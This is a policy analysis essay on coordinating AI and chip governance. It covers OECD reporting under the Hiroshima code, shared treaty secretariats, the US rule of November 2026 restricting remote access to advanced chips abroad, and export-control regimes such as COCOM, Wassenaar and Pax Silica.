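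The third benefit would be a record of what each company has told different bodies. Suppose a developer told the OECD that outside experts test all its major models, but told the AI Office that it could find no suitable expert for the latest one. Outsiders couldn't spot the contradiction, because developers send their documents to the AI Office in confidence. A secretariat that received both statements could ask the developer about it. The developer would then find it harder to make a stricter promise in one forum than in another.

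Even the existing reports have some value as a record, because they are public and dated. Readers can compare what OpenAI wrote in April 2025 with what it wrote in October 2026. With little effort, the OECD could also check what companies report about handling incidents against the OECD's incident monitor. However, the heavy use of links weakens the record, because a company that answers with a link to its own website can later change the answer by editing the page.

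### What could go wrong

A secretariat can do only what its member governments want. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) argues that although companies and civil society take part in international AI bodies, governments still set the agenda and decide how to carry out non-binding commitments. The OECD built the reporting framework because the G7 asked for it, and the list of participants seems to reflect which government is promoting the framework. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of the new version in Paris. The presidency passes to the United States in 2027, and companies may lose interest in the framework if the American government does.

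Dependence on governments also affects the content, since a text that dozens of them must approve can end up with only what the least willing will accept. All the OECD's members, seventeen other governments and the EU backed the due-diligence guidance. Civil society groups had spent two years asking for a text that set out the harms AI can do to human rights, workers and the environment. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch criticizes the final version for not doing so, although it still considers the guidance useful. OECD Watch campaigns for stricter rules, but it is right that the guidance doesn't set out these harms.

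Companies put similar pressure on the questionnaire. Most of the seventeen bodies that helped shape it were companies, and the OECD has since simplified it to attract small businesses. Simpler questions are reasonable for a start-up with five employees, but they would do harm if a developer of the most capable models could answer them just as briefly. Bogen and colleagues suggest a separate light version for organisations with little capacity, which would leave the main questionnaire as demanding as before.

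If several codes relied on one questionnaire, a weak question would weaken them all. Kerry and colleagues defend overlapping bodies partly for this reason. They compare AI governance to the internet, where traffic can take another route when one connection fails, and they expect some duplicate efforts to succeed where others don't. Their argument applies more to rules than to reporting forms, because two bodies could share a form and still set different requirements, provided that each could add its own questions.

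The last danger is that people will mistake the reports for audits. The OECD states in its disclaimers that it neither endorses the participants nor certifies that they follow the code, but its publicity is less careful. In September 2025 it announced that leading developers were making significant progress on the security and robustness of their systems (OECD, 2025). The evidence was the developers' own reports. An official who read only the announcement could easily conclude that the OECD had checked the developers' claims.

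Participants also get a listing, with their logos, under a special Hiroshima brand. A customer who sees the OECD's name beside a company's may give the company credit that an unchecked report doesn't justify. In the earlier model, that would make the weaker code's badge more valuable and draw companies away from the audited code. Bogen and colleagues recommend that each report state which parts an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and what they found. The OECD could add this without becoming an auditor. It would also help companies that already pay for outside audits. Some companies mentioned such audits in the first round, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*.

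### What happened when three chemical treaties merged their staff

Three environmental treaties have shared a secretariat for more than a decade. The Basel Convention of 1989 controls trade in hazardous waste. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 lets governments refuse imports of certain dangerous chemicals. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts pollutants that persist in the environment, such as DDT. Many governments belong to all three.

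In February 2010 the members agreed in Bali to put the treaties' secretariats under one head and to share their legal, financial, computing and fundraising services. Managers reorganised the staff into a single structure in 2012, although the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization kept its own part of the Rotterdam secretariat in Rome. Since 2013 the three treaties have held their main conferences back to back, so that governments can send one delegation.

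The aims were partly administrative, such as a lighter burden on governments and better use of money, so official reviews in 2013 and 2017 dealt largely with how well the shared services and joint meetings worked. Such savings are useful, but these findings don't show whether chemical companies handled their waste more safely.

Even after the merger, governments still report separately under each treaty, every year for Basel and every four years for Stockholm, because each has its own requirements. A shared staff can make the forms more alike, but only the members can decide to accept one form for two treaties. The OECD would face the same obstacle if it took on a second AI code.

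The three treaties set up compliance committees at very different times. Basel had one by 2002, before the merger. The Rotterdam members argued about one for years and created it by a vote in 2019, after a few governments had repeatedly blocked a consensus. Stockholm followed in 2023. By then the joint staff had served all three treaties for over ten years and knew well how Basel's committee worked. They may have helped the later agreements along, but they couldn't secure them while some members objected.

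### When secretariats have influence

In *Post-Treaty Politics* (2014), the political scientist Sikina Jinnah found that secretariats can do more than organise meetings when treaties overlap. The staff of the UN biodiversity convention, for example, wanted climate negotiators to take more interest in biodiversity. Earlier discussions had mostly treated nature as a victim of climate change. The staff promoted the idea that healthy ecosystems help people to cope with it, which gave governments a new reason to connect the two subjects.

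According to Jinnah, a secretariat is most likely to have influence when governments haven't yet formed firm preferences and when nobody else could easily do its work. This fits the chemical treaties quite well, where governments had firm views about compliance committees, so the staff had little room to change the outcome.

For AI, her conditions suggest that the OECD's staff will have most influence over matters that ministers rarely argue about, such as definitions, the order of questions and the tables that match one code to another. These details determine whether anyone can compare two companies. The staff will probably have much less say over whether someone checks the companies' answers, since both governments and companies care about that. Other organisations could also do some of the OECD's work. SaferAI has already graded companies' safety frameworks without a government mandate.

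No published study appears to isolate the effect of a shared secretariat on how companies behave. Jinnah studied relations between governments and treaties, and the research on the Hiroshima reports describes what companies wrote and what they thought of the exercise. As a modest test, researchers could use the OECD's list to compare the sixteen organisations that reported twice with similar ones that pledged to report and didn't, and see whose safety practices changed more. They would have to allow for the fact that careful companies are probably keener to report. Even then, they would be measuring only the effect of reporting under one code, because the OECD doesn't yet collect company reports for a second.

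## American chip controls and the choice of where to compute

Developers can't ignore American chip controls, whereas skipping the OECD's questionnaire has few consequences. For several years, though, a Chinese developer that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could get around the controls fairly easily by renting time on those chips in another country, apparently without anyone breaking the law. In November 2026 the US government tried to stop this.

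### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Before a supplier ships a chip, it has to check four things to find out whether it needs a licence:

1. **The chip.** BIS lists chips by technical measures, chiefly *total processing performance* (TPP). This is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.
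2. **The destination.** Until November 2026, suppliers needed a licence to send advanced chips to about forty countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).
3. **The customer.** They also need one to supply any company, anywhere, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a *restricted country*. These are China, Macau and some twenty other places under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.
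4. **The use.** Some uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, can require a licence even if the destination and customer don't.

BIS reviews each application under a published policy. Depending on the chip and the customer, it may presume refusal, presume approval, or decide case by case. The controls still apply after the first sale. A dealer in Singapore who resells a chip abroad, or passes it to another user in Singapore, may need a licence just as the original exporter did.

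### From the first controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

The first of these controls, in October 2022, covered advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. BIS wanted to limit China's ability to build advanced weapons and commit human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries*. Whether a chip needed a licence depended partly on how fast it could exchange data with other chips, so a designer could avoid the controls by slowing that connection.

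In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with one based on *performance density*, roughly how much computing a chip does for its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through intermediaries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports. BIS added the customer test in the same round of changes, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia was then no freer to buy advanced chips than its parent.

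The Biden administration went much further in its last days with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created a worldwide licence requirement, sorted countries into tiers and limited how much computing power many of them could import. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced models for the first time. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS warned at the same time that training models for Chinese companies could raise suspicions of military use, but it didn't ban ordinary commercial renting.

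The Trump administration also reversed its policy on direct sales, stopping Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip with reduced performance, in April 2025 and allowing those sales again by August. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has decided case by case on some applications to sell to China, which it previously presumed it would refuse, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule's conditions cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to US customers, and require buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

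Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. But Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it may ship to China.

### Renting abroad, and the Megaspeed case

As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* mentions allegations that the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and ByteDance preferred to train their language models in Southeast Asia for this reason.

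Renting seemed to be allowed, whereas *diversion*, which means moving chips to a place or user that the controls forbid, was always illegal. The two are hard to tell apart in trade figures because both begin with what looks like a lawful shipment to a third country.

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, provides computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asia. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated whether some of its chips were diverted elsewhere. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to trade records cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and importing the chips into Malaysia didn't itself require a Malaysian permit.

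*Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware) also reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, a common design, the total would be 7,336. But a few criminal cases can't show how much diversion goes undetected, and nobody seems to have published a reliable total for overseas renting either.

### The rule of November 2026

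BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries. A company counts as being from a restricted country if its ultimate parent is based in one, wherever the company itself is.

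At 15,832 each, 758 H100s exceed the threshold of 12,000,000. Nvidia's newer B300 is rated at about 54,000, so 223 are enough. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice that threshold each year without a licence.

An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A developer that rented 757 of them and ran them continuously at 40% of that speed would need nearly 13 months to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A cluster of this size or smaller is therefore useful for research or for running smaller models, but slow for training a very large one.

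BIS adds together the capacity of *linked data centres*, meaning sites that share work over a network as if they were one. It also counts indirect access, so if a company in an unrestricted country rents chips to train a model for a Chinese developer, that computing power counts towards the threshold.

#### What suppliers have to find out

Under American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show that it lacks knowledge, a supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

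This presumption gives suppliers a reason to insist on answers from buyers, whereas a supplier that asked few questions used to have less to explain if something went wrong. As a result, a data centre that protects its customers' privacy may struggle to buy chips.

The rule also covers chips already installed. If a data centre later starts serving restricted customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips. Centres that were already providing this much computing power have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that don't may face "future export restrictions". BIS hasn't explained what happens to a centre that applies before the deadline but hasn't received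 a licence by then.

#### Five more countries and some exemptions

Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on the products, quantities and parties involved. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, but it is still subject to the separate limit on serving restricted customers.

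The rules are looser for the United Arab Emirates. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval, and some preapproved recipients don't need one.

Computing power used only for a *commercial recommender system*, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, is exempt from the limit on restricted customers if the supplier reports it. But this exemption is uncertain because, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule's introduction contradicts it by stating that operators serving these systems will need a licence after 90 days.

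A larger gap is that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. National Law Review explains that a chip installed there hasn't been exported, so the rule doesn't restrict renting it to a Chinese company.

### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS used to hold that providing computing power over a network wasn't subject to its export rules. It gave this advice in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user.

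BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers to cloud computing. WilmerHale sees that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but the Senate hasn't.

The government replies that the rule logically extends the existing controls. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) summarises the security concerns behind it, which are that restricted users could apply large amounts of computing power to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a shift in the military balance. These dangers depend on what someone does with a chip much more than on whether they own it. This is a good argument for such a rule, but it doesn't settle whether Congress gave BIS the power to write it.

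The legal case seems strongest for new shipments, because the supplier is exporting a physical chip and BIS already controls exports for certain uses. It seems weakest for chips that a data centre installed years ago, because nobody ships anything when the centre takes on a Chinese customer, so BIS has to treat the change of use as a transfer.

BIS also maintains that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023, under a rule covering chips exported "for an entity" from a restricted country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS now interprets the phrase to include a customer that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS wants companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Companies that relied on the older advice have a fair complaint. Even Mike Lawler, the congressman who introduced the Remote Access Security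 Act, told Congress that the existing controls on physical exports didn't apply to remote access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

The administration was divided too. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that has to enforce the rule, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If officials still worry about that, they may also enforce the new rule cautiously. China's foreign ministry has called the rule economic coercion and promised to protect Chinese interests.

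Congress could settle part of the legal dispute by passing the AI Overwatch Act. The White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). With those provisions in law, BIS may no longer have to rely on a new interpretation of an old law.

### How the rule changes a developer's options

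Under the older rules, a company's nationality already mattered for deliveries, since a Chinese developer needed a licence to take delivery of advanced chips anywhere. But for renting, the location of the chips was what mattered in practice. Under the new rule, the location of the renter's headquarters matters too.

| Option for a Chinese developer | Before November 2026 | Under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
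| Buy the most advanced American chips | Licence needed, and BIS presumes refusal | No change |
| Rent more than 12 million TPP abroad | Widely thought legal without a licence | Licence needed, decided case by case |
| Rent a smaller amount abroad | Widely thought legal without a licence | No licence under the new limit, but BIS's majority-user test may apply |
| Rent in the United States | Outside the export rules | Outside the new rule |
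| Use Chinese chips | No American supplier needed, but a warning from BIS about Huawei's chips | Harder to have Chinese designs made in foreign factories |

A developer could switch rented data centres fairly quickly, but changing its headquarters and owners is much harder. BIS also requires suppliers to check indirect ownership and control, partly to catch companies that restructure to avoid the rule. So the developer has lost most of the advantage of choosing a different country.

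Under the written rules, renting is still easier than buying, because BIS reviews rental applications case by case but presumes it will refuse direct sales of the best chips. BIS hasn't said how it will decide the rental applications. If it approves most of them, the rule will mainly give the government a record of who rents what, but if it refuses most, the rule will work almost like a ban.

The effect also depends on how much of a data centre's business comes from Chinese developers. A centre with 10,000 H100s might rent 2,000 of them to Chinese developers, more than twice the threshold. Dropping these customers might cost it a fifth of its revenue until it found others, but it could lose its next order of chips if it refused to identify them. It would probably drop them or apply for a licence. A centre that rents almost all its chips to Chinese developers would lose most of its business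 by dropping them, so it has more reason to refuse to identify them and risk having only the chips it already owns.

Nvidia has told its partners that 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware. That policy fits BIS's majority test but not the new threshold. The data centre above would still need a licence, even though it rents only 20% of its chips to Chinese developers.

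Developers that can't rent enough computing power may turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, which Nvidia says have benefited from its absence from China. Many Chinese operators still prefer Nvidia's chips for their performance and reliability, so switching would hurt them at first. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American rules, but it can do little to enforce those rules inside China.

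By early December, the rule had been in force for barely two weeks, too short a time to learn whether Chinese developers have moved their training, how many data centres will apply for licences, or how BIS will treat them. The first useful evidence should come with the February deadline, followed by trade figures for the five newly added countries. Even a sharp fall in their chip imports would be hard to interpret, because the limit on restricted customers, the new licences for those countries and the Megaspeed investigations all came at about the same time.

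### Checking who uses the chips

The rule relies mainly on customer records. A data centre asks its customers who owns them, the supplier asks the data centre, and BIS can ask the supplier. Suppliers' lawyers warn of a heavy burden, since a chip seller must now investigate companies it has never dealt with. The presumption of knowledge helps BIS when a data centre stays silent, but it helps less when a data centre lies. Each company in the chain also has a reason to accept a doubtful answer, because it earns money if the sale goes ahead.

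Inspections can test those answers, but they may settle little, as the Megaspeed case shows. An inspector can count the chips in a building on one day, but that doesn't show where they were a month later or who was renting them. Commerce Department agents and Singaporean police made on-site checks in June 2025, the month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That December, Megaspeed said inspections by BIS, Nvidia, Malaysia's trade ministry and others had found no evidence of illegal transfers. In November 2026 the ministry stated that Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, had "never been cleared", and it is now investigating whether chips left Malaysia illegally, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026).

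Malaysia has required a permit to re-export advanced American chips since July 2025. Its trade minister now plans to require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use helps verify the declared imports, because thousands of busy AI chips consume a lot of electricity. A centre that declares that many chips but uses little power would merit an inspection.

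### Checking where the chips are

Another proposal would have chips report their location. In one version, a chip exchanges signals with a computer at a known place, and the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres. Real networks are slower, which makes the estimate rougher, but it could still show that a chip is far from the data centre it was sold to.

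The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips and, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, would make chipmakers notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached forbidden users. The checks could use location signals. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists site inspections and written assurances from companies as other methods. The choice of method matters because a written assurance adds little to the customer records that suppliers already have to collect.

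The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. But Nvidia already requires official partners to join its own tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, which makes it harder to argue that all tracking is impractical.

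Location checks would help much more against diversion than against renting. A chip in Malaysia gives the same location whether a Malaysian university or a Chinese developer is using it, so BIS would still need the customer records.

On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a third bill on allied suppliers of chipmaking equipment. According to Eastland, the sponsors needed no further approval for this step, but Congress still has to pass the defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee text of March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the law passed to require the checks. Rehman also objects to the text's call for "periodic" inspections, which would give operators more chance to prepare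 than random ones.

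## Agreements among supplier countries and the problem of the most lenient seller

Export controls do little to stop a buyer that can get the same goods from another country. Suppose ten countries make a certain machine, and each refuses a doubtful sale nine times out of ten. A buyer that can ask only one country has a 10% chance of getting the machine. If the countries decide independently, a buyer that can ask all ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰), because only one has to agree.

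Governments also have a reason to be lenient. When a government refuses a sale, its own company loses the business, and the refusal achieves little if a foreign competitor makes the sale a month later. Supplier countries have therefore tried to bind one another, first with a veto and later with weaker promises to consult or inform.

### COCOM and the Toshiba-Kongsberg case

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which began work in Paris in 1950. Its members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial technology to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could veto it, so the buyer in the example above would have needed ten approvals instead of one.

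But members could veto only the sales they knew about. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese authorities that it was exporting a simpler machine, which needed no exception, so the other members had no chance to veto the sales. The sales became a public scandal in 1987. American officials said the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter, although the Soviet navy had begun quieting them before the machines arrived.

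COCOM had strict rules but weak checks, and it relied on individual governments for penalties. It couldn't punish either company itself, but in 1988 the US Congress barred Toshiba Machine and a Kongsberg subsidiary from the American market for three years.

### What Wassenaar members owe each other

COCOM's 17 members disbanded it in March 1994 because a committee aimed at the East was no longer suitable after the Cold War. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. It now has 42, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023).

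Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on two lists, one of weapons and one of *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Advanced chips and the machines that make them are dual-use. Each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. The arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) state that one member's refusal doesn't oblige the others to refuse.

For the more sensitive dual-use goods, a member must report each refusal within 60 days. A member that approves an essentially identical sale within three years of another's refusal must also tell the others within 60 days. If one government refuses a sale on 1 January and reports it on 1 March, a second government could approve the same sale on 15 February without knowing of the refusal. It would then have until mid-April to report the approval, and the buyer may already have the goods by then.

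Less sensitive goods have even lighter rules. Members report refused exports of these goods in batches twice a year, and don't have to report approving an export that another member refused. These goods made up over 75% of the dual-use list in 2002, according to *Nonproliferation* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

Countries that share a control list can still apply it differently, and the most lenient seller can be the one that usually asks others to be strict. In January 2002 the United States decided to let exporters ship computers below a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia without an individual licence. That speed was nearly seven times the limit on Wassenaar's list, and several members accused Washington of acting alone. Eight months later, Wassenaar raised its limit to match.

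### Three agreements compared

The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, and the Australia Group covers goods useful for chemical and biological weapons. Both have a *no-undercut rule*, under which a member approves a sale that another government has refused only after consulting that government. The table draws on Wassenaar's documents, the nuclear group's description of itself in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), and the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015). *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) is the source for the Australia Group's membership.

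| | Wassenaar Arrangement | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before approving a sale that another member refused | No duty to consult, but must report approvals of sensitive items afterwards | Consult the member that refused (dual-use goods) | Consult the member that refused |
| Information shared | Refusals, and twice-yearly totals of approvals for sensitive items | Refusals of dual-use goods, and approved nuclear transfers to India | Refusals |
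| Members | 42 states, including Russia | 48 governments, including China and Russia | 42 states and the EU, without China or Russia |
| Secretariat | Its own small staff in Vienna | None, but Japan handles documents and meetings, and the United States runs the information system | Australia's foreign ministry |

Thirty-nine states belong to the Australia Group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement. They have agreed to consult each other before selling a chemical that another member has refused to sell, but they have no such agreement for chipmaking machines. Shared membership hasn't led Wassenaar to adopt the stricter rule. Russia's presence in Wassenaar doesn't explain the difference, because Russia also belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has a consultation rule. A likelier reason is commercial, since Wassenaar's list covers ordinary industrial goods with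 much larger markets.

A no-undercut rule is also much weaker than COCOM's veto, because a government can consult and then approve the sale anyway. The Australia Group's rule applies only if the goods are going to the same recipient, so a buyer might get around it by ordering through another company. The rule doesn't cover refusals under *catch-all* controls, which let a government stop unlisted goods it suspects are meant for weapons.

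Having a permanent secretariat doesn't seem to have helped these groups share refusals faster. In 2002 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had no secretariat, sent them electronically in two days on average, while the Australia Group, which had one, delivered them on paper once a week.

### Whether no-undercut rules change decisions

Researchers can't easily tell whether these rules have stopped many sales, because they would have to compare the sales that members approved with those that other members had refused. GAO found that the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group shared refusals but not approvals, so even members couldn't easily tell whether anyone had undercut them. An American official told GAO that sharing approvals was unnecessary because members policed themselves and the rule rested on trust.

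The records of refusals were poor too. Across Wassenaar, these two groups and a fourth that controls missile technology, three countries had issued two-thirds of the 951 refusals on record. Depending on the body, between 45% and 65% of members had never reported one. Some may have had nothing to refuse, but Australia, France and Japan informally discouraged companies from applying for licences they were unlikely to get, and other members never heard about these cases. The United States failed to report 27 refusals to the Australia Group.

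There is also no good evidence on how often buyers shop around for looser controls. *Operation and Effects of U.S. Export Licensing*, a US National Academies study, calls the evidence on how foreign buyers respond to differences in controls "strictly anecdotal".

Experts told GAO that the agreements had slowed weapons programmes and made them more expensive, for instance by cutting off suppliers of chemicals. This is probably right, but governments also used sanctions and diplomacy against the same programmes, and GAO accepted that nobody could separate the effects. Sharing approvals would at least show whether members keep the rule. This is possible, since members of the Zangger Committee, an older nuclear suppliers' body, agreed in 1974 to exchange confidential yearly reports on certain exports or licences, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026).

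### Why Washington went outside Wassenaar for chips

When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it had several reasons not to start with Wassenaar. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine eight months earlier, could block any change to the list. Under its founding text, Wassenaar "will not be directed against any state or group of states", which fits badly with controls aimed at China. Even a unanimous agreement would have left each member free to approve sales.

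The United States also didn't need 42 countries to agree. Most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment comes from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. If each seller independently refuses nine times in ten, a buyer's chance of finding a willing one falls from 65% with ten sellers to 27% with three. It falls much further if the three agree on which sales to refuse.

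The United States had been pressing the Dutch government since 2018 to keep ASML's best machines from China, according to Workers Make Possible's *Pax Silica*. In early 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on a wider range of equipment. They published no joint agreement, and Japan and the Netherlands each changed their own control lists. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and in September the Netherlands began to require licences for more of ASML's lithography machines and for some tools that deposit thin layers on chips. Neither government named China as the target. Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, describes the American controls as formally unilateral but coordinated with allies.

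Here states chose the forum, and Washington chose the smaller group to get stricter rules. This was also faster than waiting for Russia to agree, but the Dutch rules still took effect eleven months after the American ones, and buyers used the delay to buy machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML attributed much of this to older orders for less advanced machines, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to a rush to beat the controls.

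But the understanding didn't include Germany, which makes the mirrors and lasers for ASML's most advanced machines, or South Korea, which makes memory chips and some chipmaking tools. Each government also kept its own licensing policy, so two governments with the same control list could still decide differently on exports.

Other countries have since adopted similar lists without waiting for Wassenaar. In 2024 Britain, France, Canada and others introduced nearly identical limits on exports of quantum computers. That September the United States began allowing licence-free exports of certain newly controlled items to countries with equivalent controls, which gave allies a commercial reason to match its list. In 2025 the European Union added quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment to its common list, although Wassenaar's members hadn't agreed to control them.

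Even a small group of friendly governments can move slowly. Brockmann considers the Australia Group better at updating its lists than the bodies that include Russia, but finds it has had no major reform in ten years.

### Applying American law to goods made abroad

The United States can also restrict foreign companies when their own governments haven't. Under a *foreign direct product rule*, American export law covers certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment depends on them.

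The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 chip in Taiwan, and the chip's memory comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung, according to FPIF's *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*. A finished H200 could travel from Taiwan to China without entering the United States. But TSMC's factories use American equipment, so the sale can still need an American licence if the chip is powerful enough and the buyer or destination is restricted.

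The United States used such a rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It extended the approach to advanced chips in 2022 and to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024. The 2024 rule exempted equipment exported from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, but not from South Korea or Taiwan.

The exemption gave allied governments a choice between controlling their own companies' exports and leaving Washington to do it. Most governments would rather issue the licences themselves. In September 2024, for instance, the Dutch government took over the licensing of two older ASML machines that the United States had already restricted. A government that issues its own licences has some influence over individual sales, but its agreement to the controls isn't entirely voluntary.

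Applying American law abroad also complicates compliance. *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026), a US-China Business Council survey of 21 companies, reported confusion about how far the foreign direct product rule reaches, and 48% of respondents complained of unclear policy interpretations. The sample is small, and the council represents companies that want to trade with China. Still, a Korean or Japanese supplier may have to trace American technology through several stages of production, and it could reasonably be unsure whether the rule applies.

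A bigger weakness is that manufacturers may not know who their customers are. TSMC reportedly filled a Chinese company's orders for more than two million chip components that ended up with Huawei. Like COCOM's veto in the Toshiba case, the rule didn't help when the government and the manufacturer had false information about the sale.

### Pax Silica in 2026

The newest attempt at coordination is Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel and Singapore signed its first declaration in December 2025. By the end of a second summit in June 2026 there were 24 signatories. They included the Netherlands, Germany and the European Union, according to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*.

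On 15 November 2026 the original seven countries, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. They plan to draw up a joint list of critical technologies and supply chains that need protection. They also promised stronger safeguards against the theft or illicit transfer of sensitive AI technology that could give a military or intelligence advantage, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* The Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

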